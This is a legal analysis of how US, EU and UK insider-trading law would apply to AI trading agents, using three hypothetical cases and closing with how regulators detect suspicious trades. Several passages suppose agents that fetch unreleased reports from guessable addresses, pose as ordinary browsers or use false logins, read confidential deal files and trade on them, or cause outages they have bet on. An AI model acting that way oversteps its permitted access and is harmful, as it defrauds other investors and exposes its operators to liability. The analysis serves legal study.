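Someone who passes on a secret commits insider trading only if they breach a duty for personal benefit, and the recipient is liable only if they knew or should have known about the breach. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), a former insurance executive told the analyst Raymond Dirks about a fraud at the insurer, and Dirks's clients sold their shares. The executive wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing, so the Supreme Court cleared Dirks. In Salman v. United States (2016), a banker's tips reached Bassam Salman through the banker's brother. The Court held unanimously that giving a tip to a relative or friend who trades benefits the giver personally, even if the giver receives no money.

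This test works badly when an agent leaks the secret. Suppose a bank's customer-service agent mentions Alder's bid to a customer, who then buys Birch shares. The agent gained nothing, and no employee meant the remark as a gift, so the customer may have a good defence unless the account's terms required confidentiality. But if a banker deliberately used the agent to pass the tip to a friend, the banker would be the tipper.

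### Awareness

Under Rule 10b5-1 (eCFR, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*), a trade breaks the law if the person making it "was aware of" the inside information at the time. The government doesn't have to prove that the information caused the trade. Before the SEC adopted this rule in 2000, some appeals courts had required proof that the defendant used the inside information, and defence lawyers still argue that criminal convictions require this proof. A court that agreed with them could consider a rerun of the agent's decision without the deal memo, which would be irrelevant under the awareness test.

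Traders have a defence if they adopted a written trading plan in good faith before they learned the inside information, and the plan can be a computer program. Directors and officers must then wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and everyone else except the company itself must wait 30. This defence fits a conventional trading algorithm better than an AI agent. A program that sells 1,000 shares every Monday will do so whatever its owner learns, whereas an agent may read the inside information and act on it. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades also ends the plan and starts a new one, with a new waiting period, so a firm that keeps adjusting what its agent trades would probably never finish the wait.

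### Scienter

Scienter is the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires. In Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder (1976), the Supreme Court held that Section 10(b) covers intentional deception and that negligence is not enough. Appeals courts also accept recklessness, which usually means ignoring a danger so obvious that the defendant must have known about it. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the defendant acted willfully.

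Courts have found intent behind a trading algorithm by looking at the person who commissioned it. A jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after the programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that would act like a decoy. An AI agent might devise the same strategy without any such request, after a manager typed only "beat the index".

### Case A: first to trade on published news

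The agent's owner has not committed insider trading in Case A. The announcement is public, the owner owes the sellers nothing, and reacting quickly deceives nobody. The owner could be liable if it were the announcing company, or if the agent had bought an early copy of the announcement from someone with no right to sell it. But an owner who neither knew nor recklessly ignored where the copy came from would lack scienter.

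Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argued in a 2016 article that the law is inconsistent here. Yadav calls high-speed firms "structural insiders" because the access they buy from exchanges lets them act on market-moving information before other investors can. Like a director who trades before an earnings release, they have an advantage that outsiders can't match through better research. The harm is also similar, because investors who do research lose part of their reward to whoever trades ahead of them.

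US law imposes no general duty to give investors equal access to information. The Supreme Court rejected such a duty in Chiarella and again in Dirks, and a firm that pays for a faster connection does not betray anyone's confidence. Exchanges sell these services openly, although few investors can afford to use them well. Other rules limit some of the ways companies and exchanges can give certain investors information early. Regulation FD, from 2000, generally forbids companies to give material news to selected investors first. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle SEC charges that it had sent data to its direct customers before sending it to the public feed.

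Yadav's economic comparison is convincing, since a market maker loses the same amount to a fast trader as to an insider. But it supports changing market rules, perhaps by introducing batch auctions, and a court couldn't use it to convict anyone under Rule 10b-5. It also has little bearing on language-model agents, which are rarely that fast.

### Case B: a report at a guessable address

The closest precedent for Case B is SEC v. Dorozhko. In October 2007, Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, opened a US brokerage account with $42,500. At 8:06 a.m. on October 17, a hacker began trying to get the earnings of IMS Health, a health-data company, from a secure server. The hacker succeeded at 2:15 p.m., minutes after the file arrived. At 2:52, Dorozhko began spending $41,670.90 on options that would pay off only if IMS shares fell sharply within days. IMS then reported earnings 28% below expectations.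 Dorozhko sold the options within six minutes of the market opening the next morning and made $286,456.59. The SEC accused him of being the hacker.

A district judge refused to freeze the money because Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS or to the company that ran the server. The appeals court in New York disagreed in 2009. Judge Cabranes wrote that Chiarella and O'Hagan concerned silence, which is fraudulent only if there is a duty to speak, whereas everyone has a duty not to lie in commercial dealings. A hacker who lies to obtain secret information can therefore commit securities fraud without breaching a fiduciary duty.

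The case therefore depends on how the hacker got in. A hacker who lies about their identity to gain access uses deception, but outright theft may not be deceptive (Arnold & Porter, 2009). The appeals court was unsure whether exploiting a weakness in code counted as deception, and SEC Actions' *Pushing the Edges of Insider Trading* notes that it sent the case back for the lower court to decide. Crowell & Moring's *Pushing the Envelope on Insider Trading* also reads the ruling as depending on whether the hacking involved a misrepresentation. The SEC won summary judgment in 2010.

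An agent that requests an unprotected page has arguably deceived no one, since it only sent an address and the server returned the file. A similar case is that of Barry Switzer, a football coach who overheard a company director talking in the stands at a track meet and traded on what he heard. A federal judge cleared him in 1984. The SEC would have a better case if the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser, used a journalist's login or registered under a false name. In 2005 it sued an Estonian brokerage, Lohmus Haavel & Viisemann, which had become a customer of the newswire Business Wire and used a "spider" program to find other customers' unreleased announcements. The SEC could allege deception because, it said, the firm had signed up only to get inside.

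Liability could also depend on which court hears the case. Cabranes acknowledges that the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states has interpreted the same Supreme Court cases as requiring a breach of a duty to disclose. Under that reading, even a hacker who lied about their identity might escape liability under Rule 10b-5.

Prosecutors could instead use the federal computer-crime law, but they would also have trouble applying it to guessed web addresses. In 2012 a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer, whose associate had written a script that guessed web addresses at AT&T and collected about 114,000 customers' e-mail addresses. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court did not decide whether guessing an address is a crime.

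Even if the agent gained access by lying, the government would still need to show that a person had scienter. That would be easy if the owner told the agent to find earnings reports before their release. It would be harder if the owner asked only for "useful information" and was asleep during the trade, although an owner who read the agent's log the next morning and let it continue would probably be reckless. Manabat finds it hard to imagine the SEC bringing a 10b-5 case over an autonomous system that hacks and trades, partly because the agency has said it will concentrate on traditional insider trading. He still expects that some liability under the securities laws would exist.

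### Case C: the agent knew and the traders did not

The bid for Birch is material and secret, and Alder told its bank about it in confidence. A bank that used that information to buy Birch shares without telling Alder would be misappropriating it, as O'Hagan did. It is harder to determine whether the bank was aware of the bid when the agent bought the shares.

The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know. If that rule applied without exception, a bank would risk breaking the law whenever one division traded shares that another was advising on. Rule 10b5-1 in the eCFR therefore gives firms a defence if the "individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the inside information and the firm had reasonable policies to stop such individuals from trading illegally.

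Lawyers could read the word "individual" in at least three ways:

1. The individual is the portfolio manager who set the agent to work. The manager knew nothing about the bid, so the bank meets the first condition.
2. No individual made the decision. The bank can't show that a nonexistent person was unaware, so it loses the defence.
3. The agent counts as the individual. It had read the memo, so the bank loses the defence again.

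The third reading is the least likely. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute means a human being, and in 2022 a federal appeals court relied on that decision when it ruled that an AI system can't be an inventor on a patent. No court appears to have chosen between the first two readings. The first fits better if the manager approved the Birch order, and the second if the agent traded without approval. Under any reading, a bank that let its trading agent search deal folders would struggle to show that its policies were reasonable.

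Losing the defence would not prove scienter. The deal team knew the secret but did not trade, and the trading desk that owned the agent did not know it. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, an appeals court in Boston allowed prosecutors to combine what different employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to do this in securities fraud cases. They usually look for at least one person with a guilty state of mind, although some leave room for exceptions.

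Scholars have proposed ways around this. Mihailis Diamantis argued in 2020 that the law should treat a corporation's algorithms as part of its mind, and so treat the bank as knowing what its agent had read. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that because AI systems have no intentions, courts should hold their users to objective standards of care. Both proposals would make Case C easier to win, but the second would replace the scienter test, which only Congress or the Supreme Court could do for Rule 10b-5.

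For now, the SEC's best route to a fraud case is to show that a person was reckless. It could argue that a bank manager who gave an agent both deal files and permission to trade ignored an obvious danger, since researchers had published experiments in which agents traded on tips and FINRA had warned firms that agents might misuse sensitive information. The bank would answer that the experiments used invented firms and that nobody had seen an agent do this in a real market, a defense that would be much weaker after a first incident.

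If Alder bids through a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from Birch's shareholders, the SEC's stricter Rule 14e-3 applies. It bans trading on confidential information about the offer even if nobody breached a duty. But the trader must have known, or had reason to know, where the information came from, and the rule's defence for firms also refers to the "individual" who made the decision.

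### Failing to supervise

The bank could be liable even if nobody committed fraud. Federal law requires brokers and investment advisers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information, and the SEC can punish weak policies without proving an illegal trade. In 2024, the investment adviser Marathon Asset Management paid $1.5 million to settle such a case. FINRA's rules also require brokers to supervise their trading, and Manabat notes that this duty covers AI systems. The separate offence of failing to supervise somebody who breaks the law is harder to apply, because an agent is not a "person" who can break it.

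Shareholders could also sue the bank's directors under Delaware's Caremark doctrine for ignoring a known risk, but they rarely win. Manabat recommends that firms write a specific policy on AI and insider trading, but warns that regulators may use it against them. In SEC v. Panuwat, an employee of one drug company learned that it was about to be sold and bought options on another. The court treated the employer's broad insider-trading policy as evidence that the employee had a duty not to make that trade. A bank whose policy banned agents from trading on deal information would find it harder to defend a manager who let an agent buy shares in Birch's competitors.

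The penalties differ between these theories. According to PolicyRisk, a civil penalty for insider trading can reach three times the profit, or $720,000 on the $240,000 gain from Birch. Managers and firms who control an illegal trader can also owe a penalty if they failed to prevent the trade. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison for a person and a $25 million fine for a company. A supervision case would usually end in a fine and a promise to improve. That seems the most likely result in Case C, because the SEC would not have to prove what any person or AI agent knew.

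### Commodities law and the soldier's bets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, swaps and many prediction-market contracts. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, copies much of Rule 10b-5, including liability for recklessness. But Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to disclose nonpublic information. Trading on such information is generally unlawful only if the trader obtained it by deception or used it in breach of a duty to its source.

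Companies use commodity markets to hedge their own businesses, often based on plans that nobody else knows. An airline that secretly plans to add routes may buy fuel futures before it announces the routes, and its AI agent may do the same. But the airline could not buy back its own shares based on those plans. An agent that read a client's planned fuel purchase and traded ahead of it would also be misusing the client's secret, and its owner would face much the same questions as the bank in Case C.

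The "Eddie Murphy rule" gives extra protection to confidential federal information. It is named after an actor in *Trading Places*, a 1983 film in which traders try to profit from a stolen crop report. The rule prohibits federal employees from trading on confidential government information for personal gain. It also bans anyone from trading on such information if they stole or misappropriated it "by any means whatsoever". This could make Case B easier to prosecute if the unreleased file were a US inflation report and the agent traded futures, because the government might not need to prove that anyone lied. The government would still have to persuade a court that opening an unprotected page counts as stealing.

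Authorities first used the rule in April 2026, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant who helped plan the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It was also the CFTC's first insider-trading case over event contracts, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and CFTC bring insider trading charges involving event contracts* (2026). Prosecutors say Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account on December 26, 2025, and spent $33,934 on predictions about Venezuela. The CFTC alleges that he made over $404,000 in profit from more than 436,000 "yes" shares on Maduro's removal, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*.

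Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors call their theory an old one: he made money from "information that he had pledged to keep confidential", as quoted in ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). The defence replies that the information was already public, and that Van Dyke kept his promise not to disclose the operation because betting on it disclosed nothing. Judge Margaret Garnett has ruled that the defence can't tell jurors that keeping this promise is a defence to insider trading. The ruling matters for agents too, because an agent that trades on a secret usually doesn't reveal it to anyone.

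The largest dispute is whether the contracts were "swaps", which commodities law covers, or ordinary bets. A contract can be a swap if it depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Fisher (2026) reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that at an October hearing, a defence lawyer called the trades "gambling, not hedging", and Garnett asked about Venezuela's oil wealth. Tupikova (2026) reports in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* that prosecutors argued contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic".

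Garnett refused to dismiss the case and left the question for trial, where it could decide three of the five charges. Jury selection began on December 7, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026). Tupikova's *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig are not swaps. A president's removal has much clearer economic consequences than a football match, so the government could win against Van Dyke even if the Novig ruling is right.

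### The Google engineer and the case for different rules

In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to bet on Polymarket about Google's unreleased "Year in Search" rankings. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities*, put the engineer's profit at about $1.2 million. The alleged breach is simpler than the soldier's, because the information belonged to an employer. Whether the contracts are swaps may be a harder question, because the economic consequences of a list of popular searches are less obvious.

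Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) warns that the government's theory applies to anyone who misappropriates proprietary information to bet on event contracts. A company's AI agent could easily have access to such information. If an agent at Google had read the draft rankings while preparing a presentation and then placed the same bets, prosecutors would again need to show that a person intended the trades or recklessly allowed them.

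By August, members of Congress had introduced at least eight bills on prediction markets, and most would apply some version of the insider-trading ban from securities law. Macey and Enriques object that the two markets serve different purposes. Securities markets finance companies and hold households' savings, so the ban protects valuable corporate information. Prediction markets had less than $500 million in outstanding contracts, and the only thing they produce for society is a probability estimate, which informed traders make more accurate. Macey and Enriques would let exchanges set most conduct rules and punish breaches of confidence at their source.

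They consider rigged outcomes the greater danger and would bar exchanges from listing contracts on events that a trader can easily influence, such as a website outage. The manipulation of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts supports this concern. An AI agent that helps run a website could cause an outage it had bet on, and no insider-trading rule would directly address that.

Their evidence that insider trading is rare on prediction markets is less persuasive. They cite fewer than 1,000 flagged accounts out of 1.7 million, making up about 0.2% of trading volume, and contrast this with estimates that insiders trade before one in five mergers. These figures can't be compared, because the first counts suspicious accounts and the second is the share of deals with any insider trading. Insiders may also drive away market makers, which could make the probability estimates less accurate.

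Any of the bills not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. A new bill that copied Rule 10b5-1 would include its reference to the "individual" who makes the investment decision, and courts would then have to work out how that word applies to AI agents in two sets of markets.

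## How EU and UK law treat an agent's trade

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, bans people who possess inside information from using it to trade, whether or not they breached a duty. US authorities usually have to show that an inside trader deceived someone, but EU authorities don't, because EU law aims to let investors trade on an equal footing. The EU ban covers securities traded in the EU even if the trader is elsewhere, so a New York bank whose agent buys shares in Frankfurt has to comply.

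### What counts as inside information

Under Article 7, information is inside information if it is precise, has not been made public, relates to a company or a financial instrument, and would probably move the price significantly if published. It is precise if it concerns something that exists or may reasonably be expected, and is specific enough to suggest an effect on the price.

Under the US test, a large enough bid can matter even if it is unlikely, but in the EU it must be a realistic prospect. A large potential effect on the price does not lower that threshold, according to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation. But a step towards a bid, such as a board's decision on the price it will offer, can itself be inside information. Since June 2026 companies no longer have to publish these steps, but trading on them is still illegal. Inside information may therefore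 stay unpublished for longer, in files that an agent could find.

For anyone who executes clients' orders, inside information also includes information about those orders while they are pending. A broker's agent that read a pension fund's buy order and bought first would be using inside information.

### Research from public data

Suppose an agent buys satellite photographs of a supermarket chain's car parks, counts the cars and concludes that sales have risen by 6%, when analysts expect 2%. Nobody else has this estimate and it would move the share price, so it could meet the definition of inside information in Article 7. However, Recital 28 states that research based on publicly available data is not in itself inside information.

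Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, argue that data are publicly available if investors can legally obtain them, even if few can afford to. They cite an example from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, in which a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and tells a broker to sell shares in the factory's owner is using public information.

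If the agent instead finds the chain's unpublished sales figures in a bank's files, reaches the same 6% and makes the same trade, it has used inside information. For Poelzig and Dittrich, the legality of the trade depends on the information that went into the system, and a valuable conclusion from public data is not a problem.

A trade based on both public and confidential information is harder to judge. If the agent combined the photographs with a confidential email about store closures, Recital 28 would not clearly protect its estimate, because the estimate would no longer come from public data alone. The email might still be too unimportant to count as inside information, which is roughly how the US mosaic theory would treat it.

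The recital also makes an exception for research that the market routinely expects to be published. An agent that traded on a famous analyst's forecast before its release could be using inside information, even if the analyst had relied only on public data.

Poelzig and Dittrich would move this protection from a recital into the binding part of the regulation, because recitals only guide its interpretation. They would also withdraw it from programs that detect other investors' large orders and trade ahead of them. Such programs use public data, but they reduce the reward for doing research.

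### Possession and presumed use

Under Article 8, insider dealing occurs when a person possesses inside information and uses it. Use includes buying, selling, and cancelling or changing an earlier order. If a bank's agent cancelled an order to sell Birch shares after reading about the takeover bid, that could be insider dealing even though no shares changed hands. In the US, Rule 10b-5 covers only purchases and sales.

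The ban automatically covers directors, shareholders, people who learn the information through their work and people who get it through crime. It covers anyone else only if they know, or ought to know, that they have inside information.

The leading case on the use of inside information is *Spector Photo Group NV and Chris Van Raemdonck*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2009 under an earlier EU directive. In August 2003 Van Raemdonck, a manager at Spector, a listed Belgian company, placed orders for 19,773 Spector shares at an average of €9.97. Spector needed shares for a staff option scheme. The company then published news about its results and commercial policy, and by the end of the year the price had reached €12.50, a paper gain of about €50,000. Belgium's regulator fined Spector €80,000 and Van Raemdonck €20,000. They objected that the regulator had not shown that they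 bought because of the coming news.

The Court held that if an insider has inside information and trades in the shares it concerns, authorities may presume that the insider used it. The insider can try to rebut this presumption. The judges reasoned that insiders have a special responsibility to the company, that nobody trades unknowingly, and that such important information normally plays a part in the decision to trade.

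Poelzig and Dittrich think users will hardly ever rebut the presumption, because they can't retrace how a complex model reached its decision. That seems too pessimistic, because a bank that could restore the original conditions could rerun its agent's decision without the deal memo. The rerun would test what the memo changed without requiring anyone to explain the model's internal workings. Its result would matter here, though it wouldn't under the US awareness test.

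*Ten Years After* (Kinander 2019) questions how far the presumption extends. The Court's reasons concerned people with special access, such as directors, and may not apply to an outsider who comes across a secret. Recital 24 of the current regulation makes no such distinction, but Kinander considers a recital a poor basis for extending the rule. He also argues that in serious criminal cases, prosecutors should have to prove intent.

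### Whose trade and whose knowledge?

Poelzig and Dittrich argue that the regulation already covers insider dealing by an autonomous agent. They start from the fact that only a natural person (a human being) or a legal person, such as a company, can break the ban. An AI agent is neither. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a legal status for advanced robots, but the EU has not created one.

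Poelzig and Dittrich then attribute the agent's orders to whoever uses it within their organisation. The regulation generally makes companies responsible for trades that employees make on their behalf, and a company shouldn't escape that responsibility by replacing an employee with software. They say EU law must settle this, so that the answer is the same in every member state.

The ban covers anyone who acquires shares "directly or indirectly", for themselves or for someone else. A bank whose agent buys Birch shares for a client's portfolio fits that description without any elaborate theory of attribution. Article 8(5) and Recital 40 leave some questions of attribution to national law, but they mainly concern which individuals share a company's liability.

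The most controversial part of the argument is that a user can possess information that no human has read. Lawyers usually equate possession with knowledge. Poelzig and Dittrich point out that Article 8(1) uses the word "possesses", while Article 8(4) uses "knows or ought to know" for some traders, so lawmakers could have required knowledge in Article 8(1) too. They limit the argument to information the agent has actually taken in, so a memo in a folder it never opened would not count.

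The *Spector* judgment gives this reading only partial support. The judges defined insider dealing without mentioning intent, but they assumed that the person trading was aware of the trade. A user who is asleep when the agent finds a memo and trades doesn't fit that assumption.

Even if a private investor who is not automatically covered possessed inside information, Article 8(4) would still require that the investor knew or ought to have known that it was inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich's reading would therefore cover fewer private users than it first appears to.

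A bank has less to gain from disputing whether its agent's reading of the memo counts, because the bank would possess the information either way. The staff working on Alder's bid for Birch already know about it, and Article 9 assumes that a company can possess information even when its traders don't have it.

### A defence for built-in safeguards

Article 9 lists situations in which possessing inside information does not by itself show that a trader used it. They include a market maker's ordinary trading, a broker's execution of a client's order and a purchase that fulfils an earlier obligation. A company also has a defence if its internal arrangements "effectively ensure" that neither the natural person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had the information, and if the company did not encourage the trade. This defence protects banks with working information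 barriers.

The phrase "natural person" raises the same difficulty as "individual" in the US rule, since there may be no such person behind an agent's trade. Poelzig and Dittrich therefore want courts to extend the defence to companies that take reasonable technical measures to keep inside information out of an agent's input, which they call "compliance by design". What is reasonable would depend on the available technology, the risk and the cost.

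They would also offer the defence to individuals who use agents. Otherwise a bank with good safeguards could rely on it, while the employee who ran the agent would still have to rebut the presumption of use. Judges would examine the safeguards and would not need to work out what happened inside the model.

This would encourage banks to build better controls. Recital 30 also offers some support, because it says a company does not commit market abuse if an employee broke the rules even though the company took "all reasonable measures" to prevent it.

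But when an employee breaks the rules, authorities can still punish that employee. If the bank and the agent's user both had a defence, nobody would be liable for a profitable trade on inside information. For that reason, banks might prefer agents to employees. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by making the bank give up the profit.

The wording of Article 9 is a further obstacle, because a bank whose agent has read the memo will struggle to argue that its arrangements effectively ensured that decision-makers did not have the information. Even where an Article 9 defence applies, a regulator can find an infringement if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trade. No court appears to have adopted the proposed defence, so a bank would be unwise to rely on it.

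### The three test cases under EU law

| Test case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A: An agent trades first on a published announcement | Lawful | Lawful |
| B: An agent downloads an unreleased report from a guessable address | Depends largely on whether anyone used deception | Probably unlawful if the owner knew or ought to have known what the agent had found |
| C: A bank's agent reads a deal file, but its traders don't know about the bid | Fraud is hard to prove, so a supervision case is more likely | The bank has probably broken the ban unless it had strong safeguards |

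In Case A, the agent uses only public information. Poelzig and Dittrich observe that EU law allows traders to profit by reacting to announcements before the price adjusts, although this activity may make markets less liquid.

In Case B, a European regulator would not need to prove that the agent obtained the report by deception. The owner could argue that the report was already public because anyone could have opened the page, much as any passenger could have seen the burning factory. But the FCA's test excludes information that someone obtains by infringing rights of privacy, property or confidentiality. The regulator would probably have the better argument, because a company that stores a report at an unlisted address has not announced its results to investors.

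The owner's knowledge would still matter, as in the US. But the regulator would only have to show that the owner ought to have known what the agent had found, which is easier than proving recklessness.

Case C shows the largest difference from US law. The bank knew about the bid through its deal team, and its agent bought the shares, so the regulator could presume that the bank had used the information. It could establish a breach without finding a banker who had a guilty state of mind. If the agent could search deal folders freely, the bank's safeguards would almost certainly fail the test in Article 9. If the agent had seen only one mislabelled file despite an otherwise strong barrier, the result could depend on whether the court accepted Poelzig and Dittrich's defence.

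Article 30 requires member states to set the maximum fine for a company at no less than €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. But Poelzig and Dittrich warn that German authorities must also prove fault to impose a penalty, which may be impossible if nobody could have predicted the agent's decision. A criminal case would be harder still, because the EU's 2014 directive on criminal penalties requires member states to criminalise serious insider dealing when it is intentional, and nobody intended the trade in Case C.

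### Duties on trading software

Regulators can also act against weak controls without proving that an agent used inside information. Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and trading venues, applies when a firm's computer decides details of an order, such as its timing or size, with little or no human involvement. It would cover an AI agent that chooses and buys Birch shares, even if the agent took several minutes.

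The firm must have effective systems and risk controls to ensure that nobody can use its trading software for market abuse. It must also test the software, limit its orders, keep records and notify its regulator. Detailed rules require the firm to have an emergency function that can cancel all outstanding orders.

Lawmakers wrote these rules with conventional trading algorithms in mind. Testing before launch is less informative for an agent that may devise a new strategy afterwards. Poelzig and Dittrich would add a specific duty to design the system to prevent market abuse. The AFM maintains that firms are fully accountable for self-learning models, but wants supervisors to set clear accountability standards before trading agents become widespread.

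Article 17 applies to investment firms, so a private investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account would not normally be subject to its duties, although the broker has duties of its own.

The EU AI Act adds little. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, and lawmakers deliberately left securities trading out of that category because financial law already covered it. According to Poelzig and Dittrich, the Act's only remaining duty for AI trading is to make sure the people using it understand it well enough.

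The high-risk rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027, and relaxing the duty on staff knowledge. A delay would not directly affect trading agents, but Poelzig and Dittrich suggest that the high-risk requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight could serve as a model for better trading rules.

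### Civil and criminal rules in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the Market Abuse Regulation after leaving the EU, so the three test cases would probably have similar results there in civil proceedings. The FCA can impose unlimited fines without proving that the trader intended to commit market abuse.

The criminal offence, in the Criminal Justice Act 1993, is much narrower. Only an individual can commit it, and that person must know that the information is inside information and came from an inside source. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. In Case C, neither the bank nor its uninformed portfolio manager would have committed this offence. A banker who gave the agent the deal memo so that it would trade could face prosecution.

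The Act also provides a defence for defendants who would have done the same thing without the information. Rerunning the agent's decision might help a defendant who knew the information but had left the choice of shares to the agent. The court would still have to decide whether the agent's behaviour showed what the defendant would have done.

In a 2026 study of emerging risks, the FCA warns that groups of agents might commit insider trading or manipulate markets with no human involved in the trades, according to Mondaq. In July, a review led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills recommended adapting the UK's rules to increasingly capable AI, according to MLex's *UK finance regulator told to prepare for increasingly capable AI* (2026). In October, FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said that AI had magnified the risk of market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

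The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions "at speed and scale". Some of these products may need FCA authorisation from the start, while others may need it as they develop.

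Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. British financial firms must make named senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business. If a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can penalise the manager in charge of the relevant area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In Case C, the FCA could therefore investigate the manager responsible for the agent's access to deal files, even if that manager had never heard of Birch.

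## How surveillance detects trading on inside information

Until Alder announces its bid, an order for 20,000 Birch shares looks like any other, so surveillance mostly begins after the announcement. Once the price has jumped, software searches the preceding weeks' trades for suspiciously well-timed purchases, and investigators then try to find out what the buyers knew.

### From an order to a court case

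In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail records orders in listed shares and options from when a broker receives them until they trade or the customer cancels them. In February 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting customers' names, addresses and birth years to it, so investigators have to get those elsewhere. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) lists two of their other tools: Electronic Blue Sheets, which are targeted requests for trading data, and tips to the SEC's whistleblower programme.

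EU investment firms must report each completed trade to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The reports identify buyers and sellers, so the regulator can follow one investor across many brokers and venues. They don't include orders that never traded. If the bank's agent had cancelled a sale of Birch shares after reading about the bid, only the broker's and the venue's records would show the cancellation.

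A suspicious trade then typically goes through these steps:

1. **Alert.** Software at the broker, the exchange or the regulator finds that an account bought Birch shares shortly before the bid and made an unusually large profit.
2. **Review.** An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as a newspaper rumour, a broker's recommendation or a savings plan that buys Birch every month.
3. **Link.** Investigators compare the account's owner with the people who knew about the bid. EU law requires companies and their advisers to keep lists of those people. A shared employer, address or phone call may connect the two.
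4. **Referral.** A broker or exchange reports its suspicion to the regulator, which can open an investigation and eventually bring a case or pass it to prosecutors.

Most suspicions go no further than the review. UK firms must send the FCA a report whenever they suspect market abuse. The FCA received 3,806 such reports in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing. Of those, about 95% involved shares and only 131 involved bonds. Hickman and Rose's *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs* (2026) calls these reports one of the main triggers for investigations. The 21% drop in insider dealing reports could mean that there was less insider dealing or that firms reported less of it.

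The FCA tries to assess each report within 30 days, and then either closes it or opens a preliminary review to gather more information. According to the FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), reports took an average of 80 days to close in 2024, including any review. Few lead to a full investigation, which the FCA calls an operation:

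| Stage at the FCA | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports of suspected insider dealing, 2025 | 3,124 |
| Preliminary reviews open on September 30, 2025 | 71 |
| Market-abuse operations open on March 31, 2026 | 22 |
| Market-abuse operations opened in the year to March 2026 | 3 |
| Insider-dealing cases that led to prison sentences in the same year | 2 |

The FCA thus opened about one market-abuse operation for every thousand reports of insider dealing. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because several firms may report the same trade and a report may add to an existing case. The two cases in the last row led to prison sentences totalling 11 years. The law firm Ashurst obtained figures under freedom-of-information law that list 37 insider-dealing cases among 376 involving firms or individuals, but a single operation can cover several people. For comparison, the SEC brought a few dozen insider-trading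 cases a year in the early 2020s.

### Unusual prices and volumes

The oldest statistical test asks whether a share rose more than the wider market can explain before the news came out. For each day *t*, the abnormal return is:

AR(*t*) = *R*(*t*) − [α + β · *M*(*t*)]

Here *R* is the share's return and *M* is the market's. The analyst estimates α and β from an earlier, quiet period, and β measures how strongly the share normally follows the market. The analyst then adds up the abnormal returns over *n* days and divides the sum by σ√*n*, where σ is their usual daily standard deviation.

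Suppose Birch rose 6% in the two days before the bid while the market rose 1%, and that β is 1.2 and α is zero. The abnormal return is 6% − 1.2% = 4.8%. If σ is 1.5%, that is 4.8 / (1.5 × √2), or about 2.3 standard deviations. A rise that large would happen by chance a little over 1% of the time.

The test for unusual volume works in much the same way. If Birch normally trades 400,000 shares a day with a standard deviation of 100,000, a day with 700,000 is three standard deviations above normal. But the agent's 20,000 shares would raise the day's volume by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Unusual volume can suggest that many people knew about a bid, but this test would almost certainly miss the agent's trades.

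The FCA uses similar tests to judge the market as a whole. Its market cleanliness statistic is the share of UK takeovers in which the price rose abnormally in the two days before the announcement. According to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*, this was 41.1% in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. Figures from before 2024 are not comparable because the FCA changed its method. A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Revises Market Cleanliness Statistic Methodology* (2024) explains that the new version also covers price moves on the day of the announcement and compares each share with the market, so general turmoil affects the result less.

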